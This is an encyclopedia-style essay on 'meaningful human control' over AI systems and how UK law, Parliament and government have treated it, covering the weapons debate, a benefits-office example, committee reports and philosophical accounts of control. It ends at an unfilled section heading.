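# Meaningful human control over AI systems in UK regulation

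## The phrase, its origin and how the UK regulates AI

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep real power over what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, and should answer for the result. Control is meaningful when identifiable people can understand, direct and stop a system well enough that others can fairly hold them responsible for what it does. The phrase started in the debate on autonomous weapons. UK politicians, regulators and campaigners now use it, or similar wording, when discussing welfare claims, military targeting and the most capable AI models.

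An example shows why the phrase includes the word "meaningful". Suppose a fraud-detection system flags 140 claims for a council benefits officer to review. It gives each claim a risk score and recommends suspending payment. In a seven-hour day, the officer has three minutes per claim, and some of the files are forty pages long. She looks at the score, skims the summary and presses "approve".

A person took part in every one of those decisions, and the council could truthfully tell a claimant so. But the officer never knew enough about a claim to disagree with the software, and reading even one file properly would have delayed the rest of the queue. If the software was wrong and a family went without money, her name is on the record, although she had little chance of catching the mistake. She signed off the decisions without controlling them, and that would be enough to satisfy a rule that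 requires only human sign-off.

### From weapons to civilian AI

Article 36 is a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. It is named after the article of the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2013 it published a paper on UK policy towards autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action (states still disagree on the exact definition). Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this settled very little until somebody said what that control consisted of. A commander who launches a machine that then spends hours searching a wide area and choosing its own targets has exercised some control by launching it. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each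 individual attack.

The phrase spread quickly. Several delegations used it when states held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. It appealed to governments partly because they could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is. But two governments can endorse the phrase and mean quite different things by it.

The problem also arises with technologies other than weapons. Whenever a machine proposes or acts faster than a person can check, the person may no longer be deciding anything, which is why writers on driverless cars and medical software adopted the phrase. European data protection law had separately reached a similar point. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so regulators had to say how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category, and they said that token involvement is not enough.

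By late 2026 the language had reached consumer products. When Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, reminded firms of their duties. It stressed that consumers must have meaningful control over how much access and autonomy they grant to such agents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In this use, the person in control is a customer deciding what software may do with her accounts, rather than a commander choosing a target.

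### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the discussion uses the engineering shorthand "loop" for the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A person is *in the loop* when the system can do nothing until they approve the action, as with the benefits officer. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they supervise and can intervene, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene in time, as when software blocks a suspicious card payment within milliseconds, though a person may get involved if the customer complains.

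These labels describe a person's position in the decision process, which is easily confused with how good their control is. A supervisor on the loop who has a working stop button and ten minutes' warning may well have more control than an officer who approves every case. The category can also change without any redesign. If a system comes to act faster than its supervisor can react, the supervisor is out of the loop, whatever role the manual assigns them.

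In March 2026 US weapons hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolgirls. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, discussed the strike in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). The first reaction was to blame AI, but she said people had built a targeting system, Project Maven, that ran so fast that a failure to update its database became lethal. She argued that nobody checked whether the target was legitimate because nobody could at 1,000 decisions an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each. Her short speech drew on other people's research and isn't enough to establish what happened at Minab, but it describes a more severe form of the time constraint the benefits officer faces.

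### Existing regulators and existing law

The UK has no general AI Act like the one the European Union passed in 2024. It relies instead on the law that already covers whatever the AI is doing. Data protection law applies if a system handles personal data, equality law if it discriminates, and the Online Safety Act if it runs on a social media platform. The regulator for each field enforces the rules. The Conservative government set out this approach in a White Paper in March 2023, which gave regulators five broad principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision) but did not create a statutory duty to apply them.

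Labour has kept the approach since taking office in July 2024. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who answered the June debate for the government, called AI a general-purpose technology and argued that regulators should regulate most systems at the point of use, since they understand their own sectors and the risks to consumers there. Hansard records that ministers wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026, asking each for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation. Lloyd also pointed to a planned "regulating for growth" Bill, which would create sandboxes, controlled settings where firms can test new products. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, worried that a successful sandbox trial could end with ministers permanently switching off the law in question.

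As a result, a duty to keep a person in charge exists only where a particular statute, regulator or department has written one, and its form varies. The benefits officer works under data protection law, and a soldier works under Ministry of Defence policy. The company that trained the model underlying the benefits software has no general duty to design it so that an official can understand or overrule it.

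Lord Markham, a Conservative, made a fair case for the system on grounds of expertise, telling the same debate that no single regulator could act across business, health, education, defence and the media. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took a similar line with a parliamentary inquiry, saying it did not think AI's challenges to privacy were "insurmountable under the current legislation". The system is harder to apply between sectors. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative peer who had called the debate, asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, observed that the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias and automated decisions, are the same ones that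 arise everywhere else. He wanted one set of principles, with adjustments by sector.

The most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI, fit this scheme worst because they belong to no single sector. For these models, the government relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body that ministers set up in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. By June 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd said its findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the main American developers, to strengthen their safeguards. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, noted that when Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, AISI was the only non-American government body to receive it for safety testing. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)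 puts the annual budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

All of that depends on goodwill. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, points out that developers work with AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power. It can't make a company share a model, and it can't stop a release. No Act protects its existence either, and Tarassenko warned that a future government could repurpose or close it overnight. He had proposed a Private Member's Bill to make it an independent statutory body, but was unsuccessful in the ballot that allots debating time. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite lesson from the Mythos case. He thought a company handing over its model for testing showed that firms already have commercial reasons to take safety seriously.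 That may be true of Anthropic, but it is harder to see why it should be true of every developer, an objection that Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, made in the same debate.

### The promise of July 2024

Labour once planned to go further. The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's programme for the session of Parliament, included a commitment to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. This was always narrower than a general AI Act, since it would have applied to only a handful of companies and would not have covered the council's fraud software.

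No such bill appeared. In October 2025 a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation was rumoured to have been delayed until the new year. The witness expected the scope to be very narrow, since the government had talked of regulating "tomorrow's models, not today's". The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not include an AI regulation bill.

In June, Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the commitment in favour of what he called a weaker approach, and Lord Clement-Jones called it a manifesto promise "abandoned without explanation". Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, also pressed Lloyd for the reason. She repeated that AI has many uses and that regulators know their sectors, and added that laws such as the Online Safety Act already cover some of it. Her answer supports regulating uses of AI through existing bodies, but it doesn't explain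 why ministers changed their minds, because AI already had many uses in July 2024 and the promise concerned developers.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the Lords debate

The longest-running attempt at a general law is Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill (one introduced by an individual parliamentarian without government backing). The Lords passed a first version in May 2024, but it lapsed shortly afterwards because of the general election. Lord Holmes introduced the bill again in March 2025, and it lapsed again when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026.

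The bill would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators. It would check that they take account of AI, look for gaps between them and keep their approaches consistent. Firms that develop or use AI would appoint an AI responsible officer. This is perhaps the most interesting clause for human control because it puts a named person inside the organisation behind the system, although naming an officer doesn't by itself give them the time or authority to overrule anything.

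The debate of 4 June 2026 was not a stage of the bill. It was a Question for Short Debate, an hour in which peers get a couple of minutes each and nobody votes. Most of those who spoke wanted new law of some kind, but their remedies varied a good deal:

- Baroness Alexander of Cleveden (Labour) asked about compulsory testing of high-risk AI before release, and about regulating its development as well as its use.
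- Lord Harper preferred a short Act obliging existing regulators to apply common principles.
- Baroness Harding of Winscombe (Conservative) wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology in the 1980s, and no hurried legislation.
- Lord Young wanted no new domestic rules. He feared they would favour large firms that can afford compliance departments, and he suggested negotiating common rules with the United States.

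Clement-Jones cited findings from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. This shows wide support for having a regulator, but it is much weaker evidence of which of these designs people would pick.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

Three months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights made the fullest case for a general Act in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee has up to six members from each House of Parliament, drawn from several parties. Its inquiry began in July 2025, received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, technology firms, regulators and the Minister for AI.

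Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported that experts told the inquiry the government's approach would fail to deal with large-scale harms. The Committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that scan faces in public places without consent. Because the inquiry collected testimony, it is better evidence of gaps in the law than of how often people are harmed by them.

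The main gap the Joint Committee on Human Rights found is that existing law applies mostly at deployment, when an organisation puts a system to use. Regulators can't test a system before its release or block a release that worries them. Developers, the companies that build the systems, can use contracts to pass liability to deployers, who often have less money and know less about how the system works. The Committee believes responsibility should sit with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

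It therefore asked for an AI Bill with duties along the whole supply chain. Everyone who designs, adapts or uses a system would have to carry out due diligence, depending on their role and how serious the risk is. In the benefits office, that could mean different checks for the company that trained the underlying model, the contractor that turned it into a fraud detector, and the council. Human control depends on these wider duties because the council can give its officer more time, but only the people who built the software can make it display the reasons it flagged a claim.

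The rest of the bill would regulate AI by level of risk. Low-risk systems would face light requirements, high-risk ones would need approval in advance, and Parliament would ban a few uses after public consultation. These could include subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions. Organisations would have to tell people when and how they use AI in ways that could significantly affect them. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations in all.

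To enforce this, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single, independent statutory oversight body. It would be the first point of contact for concerns about AI, monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and have the power to punish organisations that broke the rules. This body would be much stronger than Lord Holmes's coordinating authority, but the objection to it is also stronger. In *AI & Human Rights*, written for the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that one regulator for every sector is ambitious, could impose a single approach on very different industries, and may lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare. They add that an Act would take time to draft, so it would not help people at risk today.

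The objection about expertise is strong if the new body replaces the existing regulators, but weaker if it handles what nobody handles now, chiefly the developers, and leaves clinical questions to the medicines regulator. A bill would have to set out which responsibilities the new body takes on, and that would probably be the hardest part to draft.

A second committee has since reached a similar conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of any "power to stop" an unsafe system. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants legislation in the next session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and forbid deployment.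 Both committees decided that voluntary cooperation is too weak and that duties must begin during development, although the human rights committee started from the people AI systems affect and the business committee from frontier models and public trust.

### The government's answer

Ministers had two months, until 14 November 2026, to answer the human rights report, and the government has now published its response. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the government does not commit to a dedicated AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or putting AISI on a statutory footing, and says it will keep the current framework under review.

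That is close to what ministers had been saying all autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). The government was firmer on a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who also chairs the human rights committee, had put the ban forward, and more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that a ban is not the right approach.

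Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. The first is roughly that AI does what people want, and that people can notice when it goes wrong and step in. Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

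The Prime Minister announced no AI Bill, and the only legislation he promised to pass deals with cyber security. He asked the companies to be transparent rather than requiring it, and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He now wants independent checks on developers to be an international norm, but AISI can carry them out only on models that developers agree to share. An international agreement may come first and a statute follow. For now, the principle is government policy but does not bind developers in UK law.

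The demand for human control therefore arises in three settings, each governed differently. Data protection law applies to decisions about people, such as the benefits officer's, and the human rights committee wants it to be clear that having someone in the loop is not enough. For weapons, the government is committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" as a matter of policy, not statute. Frontier AI is subject only to voluntary testing, and the committee's proposed prohibitions would cover developing systems powerful enough to evade human control.

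## What makes human control meaningful

The Prime Minister says that humans must always retain control over AI systems, but he does not say what a person has to know and be able to do to have it. Campaigners, military analysts and diplomats have answered with lists of working conditions that an inspector could check, such as whether the operator had time to read the file. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands instead asked how a person must be connected to a machine's behaviour before it is fair to blame them for it. The benefits officer with three minutes per claim is not in control on either approach, but the two approaches differ on whether somebody else might be.

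### The conditions in policy writing

In a background paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Article 36 (2016) started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. It also assumed that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is going on, does not meaningfully control the weapon.

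Most attempts to say what control does require have come from the weapons debate, but the conditions carry over to civilian systems without much strain. Put together, they come to six:

- The person has accurate information about the system, including how it fails, and about the situation in front of them.
- They have time to think before the decision takes effect.
- They are competent, with enough training and experience to use the information.
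- They have the authority to refuse, and their employer will not punish them for using it.
- They have a means of intervening that works, whether that is a stop button or a way to restore a payment.
- Everyone knows who answers for the outcome.

Nobody proposed exactly this set of conditions. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), compares several lists. The strictest came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, in 2014. The committee wanted a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, to take an active part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and to be able to abort it quickly.

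Horowitz and Scharre (2015) asked for less in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for an American think tank. They wanted informed and conscious decisions, enough information to be sure that the action is lawful, and a weapon that its makers have tested and its operators have trained to use. They left out the power to abort because they had looked at how soldiers already fight, including with shells that cannot be recalled once fired. Article 36 included predictable and reliable technology, and accountability for the people who build and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

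Governments have since added human powers over the system's task. *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Masoud Zamani, Lieber Institute, 2025) summarises the elements that states gave the UN Secretary-General for a 2024 report. The states said people should be able to limit the types of target, restrict where and for how long the weapon operates, change its objectives and switch it off.

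None of these lists covers the authority to refuse in much detail. A commander has it by rank, so perhaps it seemed unnecessary to mention. In an office, it may be the first condition to be lost. An official whose manager counts how many claims she clears can have the information and the training and still not feel free to refuse.

All six conditions come in degrees, and none of the lists quantifies them. Article 36's rule of thumb is that, in environments of equal complexity, a user has less control the larger the area a system covers and the longer it runs by itself. This is because people move in and out of the area, and the commander's aims may change after launch. Complexity matters too, since a large stretch of open sea can be easier to understand than a small piece of land. The same reasoning applies to fraud software that runs all year on thresholds chosen in January.

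### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, thought it hard to judge proposals like these without a theory of control, so they borrowed one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would, in a wide enough range of circumstances, produce a different action. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to step outside and help an injured stranger but be unable to, and is excused because the phobia doesn't respond to those reasons. Second, the process must be the person's own, which brainwashing, for example, would prevent.

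Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on what happens inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to machines and turned the two tests into necessary conditions for meaningful human control. When a commander acts through a drone, or a council through its software, the machine becomes part of the process by which people act, and both tests apply to the whole arrangement.

Their *tracking* condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the outcome. A system that meets this condition would behave differently if the facts changed in a way that mattered morally, or if the relevant people's reasons changed.

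A good record is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Fraud software could pass a trial the same way if the dishonest claimants in the trial had often moved house and the software learned to flag people who move. Once in use, it would suspend payments to honest families who had changed address.

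The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else. In a split-second emergency, airline pilots defer by default to the plane's collision-avoidance system. A pilot should check beforehand that the equipment will let him do what he ought to, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for most of that checking. If they failed, the responsibility may be theirs.

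Neither condition explicitly requires a person to approve individual actions, and writers disagreed about whether such approval was necessary. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argued that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch keep control, even if nobody takes part when the weapon fires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda on the principle. Tracking depends on how the system would respond, and tracing depends on what somebody understands, so both can be in place before the machine starts.

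Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought Roorda trusted existing procedures too much. Before each launch, a general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. Requiring generals to make these judgements doesn't ensure that they can. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubted that any existing weapon could track the reasons that matter on a chaotic battlefield, such as the difference between a civilian and a civilian who has joined the fighting.

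Under this theory, meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and launches it anyway to gain an advantage, has meaningful control of it. The attack is a crime, and the commander is clearly responsible for it.

Control can also be lost when understanding of a system and responsibility for it are split between different people. Suppose the programmers understand a weapon's limits but assume that commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No single person meets both parts of the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm. The same could happen between a software contractor and a council.

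The theory is probably weakest at the word "relevant", because somebody has to decide whose reasons a system should track and how reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the theory may still disagree about whether a given system satisfies it, because they hold different values. In the benefits office, a family's need for money this week and the council's duty to protect public funds are both good reasons, and the theory doesn't rank them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity in the framework and set out to resolve it so that designers could put the idea into practice.

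### From theory to design

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn tracking and tracing into four properties that an engineer could build. The team came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, design and ethnography. They developed the properties by brainstorming solutions and grouping them, so the properties are reasoned proposals, not experimental findings. One example is a hiring system that scores video interviews using candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

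They first ask for a *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can safely drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the term to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. The hiring firm would have to write down the moral reasons at stake, such as reducing discrimination and letting candidates decide how they present themselves, and then keep the software within the limits those reasons set. They concede that moral limits will stay blurred, so people must judge when to depart from them and may conclude that AI should not be used for the task.

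People and software also need compatible *representations* of the task and of each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the automation is still steering after it has handed back control. In hiring, a model that scores "teamwork" has to measure roughly what the employer and the candidate both understand by the word.

The most useful property for lawyers is probably the third, which takes a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

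ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they can control, and should be held responsible only for what they have authority over. Being able to control something includes having the tools and time to do so. If a car alerts its driver only at the last second, the driver has the authority to steer and is blamed for the crash, but cannot realistically prevent it. A hiring manager who merely signs off selections made by software is in a similar position, even though the firm's rules give her the final say.

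The last property is a two-way link between human decisions and the system's actions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the design or use of a system should know at the time that they are responsible for what follows. For any outcome, an investigator should be able to find the human decisions that led to it, so organisations have to log those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. That condition required a person with the right understanding to exist, but not that anyone could find them.

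Later writers have paid more attention to the people around the operator. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises a leading weapons framework for leaving out everyone else who influences the system. He reviews research on driverless cars that distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which explain how a system carries out a strategy, from *distal* reasons, which explain why it has that strategy. A driver supplies proximal reasons, while society supplies distal ones through its values and norms. Some of this research scores how much control each person in the chain can exert. In the benefits system, the officer might well score lower than the contractor who chose the thresholds.

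Liu and Xu (2025) survey much of this literature in the chapter *Human-controllable AI*. They define meaningful control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and they match the human role to the risk. Software could do routine work, such as data entry, on its own. On moderately risky tasks, such as content moderation, it could propose decisions under human supervision. On high-risk tasks, such as surgery or the use of weapons, it should only support the person making the decision.

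They add that the person's decision has to take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis and the software blocks the correction, the doctor is not in control. But they also cite a warning from Boardman and Butcher's 2019 work on military AI that too much human input can cause delays and mistakes. Both that warning and the theory of tracking and tracing are hard to reconcile with a rule that a person must make the final decision in every high-risk case.

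### Oversight, judgement, vetoes and explanations

*Humanwashing* (2026) notes that AI developers often reassure sceptics by promising a human in the loop. Oversight, human judgement, a veto and an explanation can each exist without meaningful control, though promises of them can sound like the same thing.

Oversight is work that someone does while a system runs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places the overseer outside the normal chain of decisions, to monitor the system and step in when needed. A person who must approve every case is part of that chain, and they are not overseeing the system if they approve everything automatically. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe, including the harms that human intervention introduces. An overseer can do this without any say over the system's purpose, while someone who set every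 important limit in advance may have control over the system without doing any oversight.

The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". According to Zamani's Lieber Institute article, it told the UN that a focus on "control" would obscure the real difficulties, and that no fixed level of human judgement suits every context, since computers perform some functions better. This is a reasonable point about how much judgement a task needs, but control also requires a way to act on that judgement. A benefits officer might see at once that a flag is wrong but find that the software has already stopped the payment.

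A veto lets a person reject what a system proposes, but not influence what it proposes or leaves out. A hiring manager can remove names from the software's shortlist but may never learn about a good candidate the software left out.

Liu and Xu argue that control requires explainability, meaning that people can follow the logic behind a system's output. They point out that a judge cannot assess an AI recommendation for a heavy sentence without knowing whether it rests on the facts of the crime or on earlier convictions. That seems right for decisions about individuals. But an explanation gives the person who receives it no power over the decision. A claimant could know exactly why the council stopped her money and still be unable to change that. Explainability may also not always be necessary. Tracing requires somebody to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, and thorough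 testing can sometimes show this even when nobody can explain the system's inner workings.

Legal responsibility can also exist without control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some civil liability requires only a causal link to the harm, while criminal liability usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court may therefore order a company to pay for harm it could not have prevented.

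Crootof describes the reverse case, in which a trained and well-informed operator launches a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something unpredictable and seriously violates the laws of war. People were in control by most definitions, but nobody acted wilfully, so nobody can be convicted under international criminal law. She proposes a separate form of civil liability, "war torts", to compensate the victims.

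The test of meaningful human involvement in UK data protection law is narrower than all of these because it concerns whether a person took a real part in a particular decision.

### Three hard cases

The accounts differ on whether human control is meaningful in three common arrangements. In the first, an operator has ten seconds to approve or reject each action. In the second, a commander sets the area and period in which a weapon may attack, launches it and cannot call it back. In the third, a supervisor has a working stop button but no way of knowing when to press it.

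| Who is supposed to be in control | Operational conditions | Tracking and tracing | Four design properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with ten seconds to approve | No, unless the question is very simple | Possibly, through somebody else | No, if the operator carries the responsibility |
| Commander who sets limits and cannot intervene | The lists disagree | Yes, if the limits exclude what the weapon cannot handle | Doubtful |
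| Supervisor who cannot tell when to stop | No | Only through somebody else | No |

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in a recent conflict were similarly hurried, approving the outputs of targeting software in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the software had classified the person. These approvals would not count as meaningful control under any of the policy lists, because the officers had too little time or too little information.

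Ten seconds can be enough, however, if a ship's crew have already established that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby and the operator only has to confirm that a missile is still approaching.

On the tracking and tracing account, the operator's ten seconds hardly matter. The system is under meaningful control if it responds to the right reasons and a commander understands it and accepts responsibility, even though the operator herself doesn't have that control. The rule about ability, authority and responsibility adds a protection that the account lacks, because it forbids the organisation from blaming her when something goes wrong.

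The accounts disagree most about the commander. The Committee for Robot Arms Control would say he lacks control because he cannot abort the attack. The list in the Secretary-General's report also implies this if read literally. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would allow the arrangement. They argued in Just Security that a definition which excludes weapons in uncontroversial use for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. Article 36 takes a position in between, saying that some capacity to intervene may be necessary when a weapon operates for longer. Calvert lists the arrangement as "boxed autonomy", one of three policies for controlling autonomous weapons. The other two are human control of every critical event and constant human monitoring of the weapon.

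Tracking depends on whether the limits on a system's use keep it out of situations it cannot handle. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a tank doesn't need to recognise a school bus if it operates for twenty minutes over desert that the commander knows to be empty of civilians. If the commander extends those limits to a whole town for a whole day, tracking fails, because reasons not to attack will certainly arise and the weapon won't respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

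In this case, the four properties are stricter than the theory they came from. Limiting the weapon to a set area and time is a good example of a design domain, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation and bring it back within its limits, which this commander can't do. The original theory seems right for a twenty-minute flight over empty desert, but the case for the stricter view gets stronger the longer the weapon stays in the air.

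The supervisor does not have control, but her employer would still comply with a badly drafted regulation that required only a working means of intervention. She has that means but lacks the information, and perhaps the competence, to use it well. She doesn't qualify as an overseer under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, because she cannot monitor anything. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe how a driver in a fully autonomous car can end up in a similar position, losing track of the road and gradually losing the skill to drive while keeping the formal authority to take over.

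A designer elsewhere could still satisfy the tracking and tracing account by understanding the system and accepting responsibility for it. But if the designer relies on the supervisor to catch errors while the supervisor relies on the design, they recreate the responsibility gap between the programmers and the commanders.

These verdicts reflect a disagreement about whether control belongs to a person at a particular moment or to an organisation over time. The second view fits how institutions work, but a requirement for "at least one" person with the right understanding is too weak on its own for decisions about the public. An engineer in another country may understand the fraud software perfectly and accept the blame for its mistakes, but that does not help a claimant whose payments have stopped. She needs someone she can reach who has the time and authority to correct the mistake.

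### Is the phrase too vague for law?

Even supporters admit that the phrase "meaningful human control" means little by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) called the requirement "little more than an empty box" as the debate then stood. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook wants states to adopt the standard but describes it as useless and possibly harmful without refinement, and proposes a three-factor test to give it content. Zamani thinks it can guide how states review weapons before deployment, but doubts that it works as a test on the battlefield. He points out that Article 36's 2013 paper already used it in two ways, as a duty to keep control over each attack and as a line marking which weapons governments should not develop.

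Crootof shows how widely interpretations of meaningful human control can vary. One state might require informed human approval of every action, another might require only a human veto, and a third might treat the original programming as sufficient control. If all three could sign the same treaty without changing their practices, the treaty would achieve very little.

Article 36 replied that critics who focus on the word "meaningful" miss the point, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be equally vague until somebody said what human control must consist of. The same applies to the Ministry of Defence's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". On this view, "meaningful" marks a threshold that negotiators still have to define. That is a reasonable position in diplomatic talks, but it gives little help to a judge who has to decide a case before negotiators agree on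 a definition.

A better reply is that law contains many open standards. Crootof compares "meaningful human control" with two existing rules, the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both are clear in extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement in between. States can accept a general principle first and work out its meaning later, and an open standard can cover technology that its drafters did not foresee.

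"Reasonable care", the standard in the law of negligence, is a more familiar example. A surgeon and a lorry driver both owe it, and the standard is useful even though it requires different things in an operating theatre and on a motorway. Meaningful control could likewise take ten seconds in one setting and an hour in another.

The comparison with reasonable care is limited because international weapons law has far fewer court decisions. Reasonable care has a settled meaning in many situations because injured people sue, judges apply the standard to the facts and publish their reasons, and later courts follow them. In Crootof's example, the open standard in weapons law did not settle whether anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful. Campaigners said they were because they are inherently indiscriminate, and the United States answered that mines which deactivate themselves are not. The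 charge of vagueness is weaker against a UK civilian statute than against a treaty, because UK regulators issue guidance and people can complain, appeal and sue.

The standard can also be made more specific without waiting for cases. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want to derive people's duties from principles that already apply, such as telling civilians from combatants, keeping someone responsible and respecting human dignity, rather than keep arguing about what an autonomous weapon is. As Calvert describes it, their approach produces if-then rules that specify the kind of control a person must exercise over a weapon, given its mission, where it is used and how it works.

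The six operational conditions could help a court in a similar way. A judge could safely say that three minutes is too short for a forty-page benefits file, even if the judge could not say how many minutes every claim needs.

Crootof would reject any reading of meaningful human control that gives people more control but puts soldiers or civilians in greater danger. For example, a defensive system that intercepts an incoming missile before the crew know about it should not have to wait for their approval. What counts as meaningful depends partly on why people want human control. Crootof's limit is easy to accept if the purpose is to protect people, but much harder for someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

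## The arguments for requiring human control

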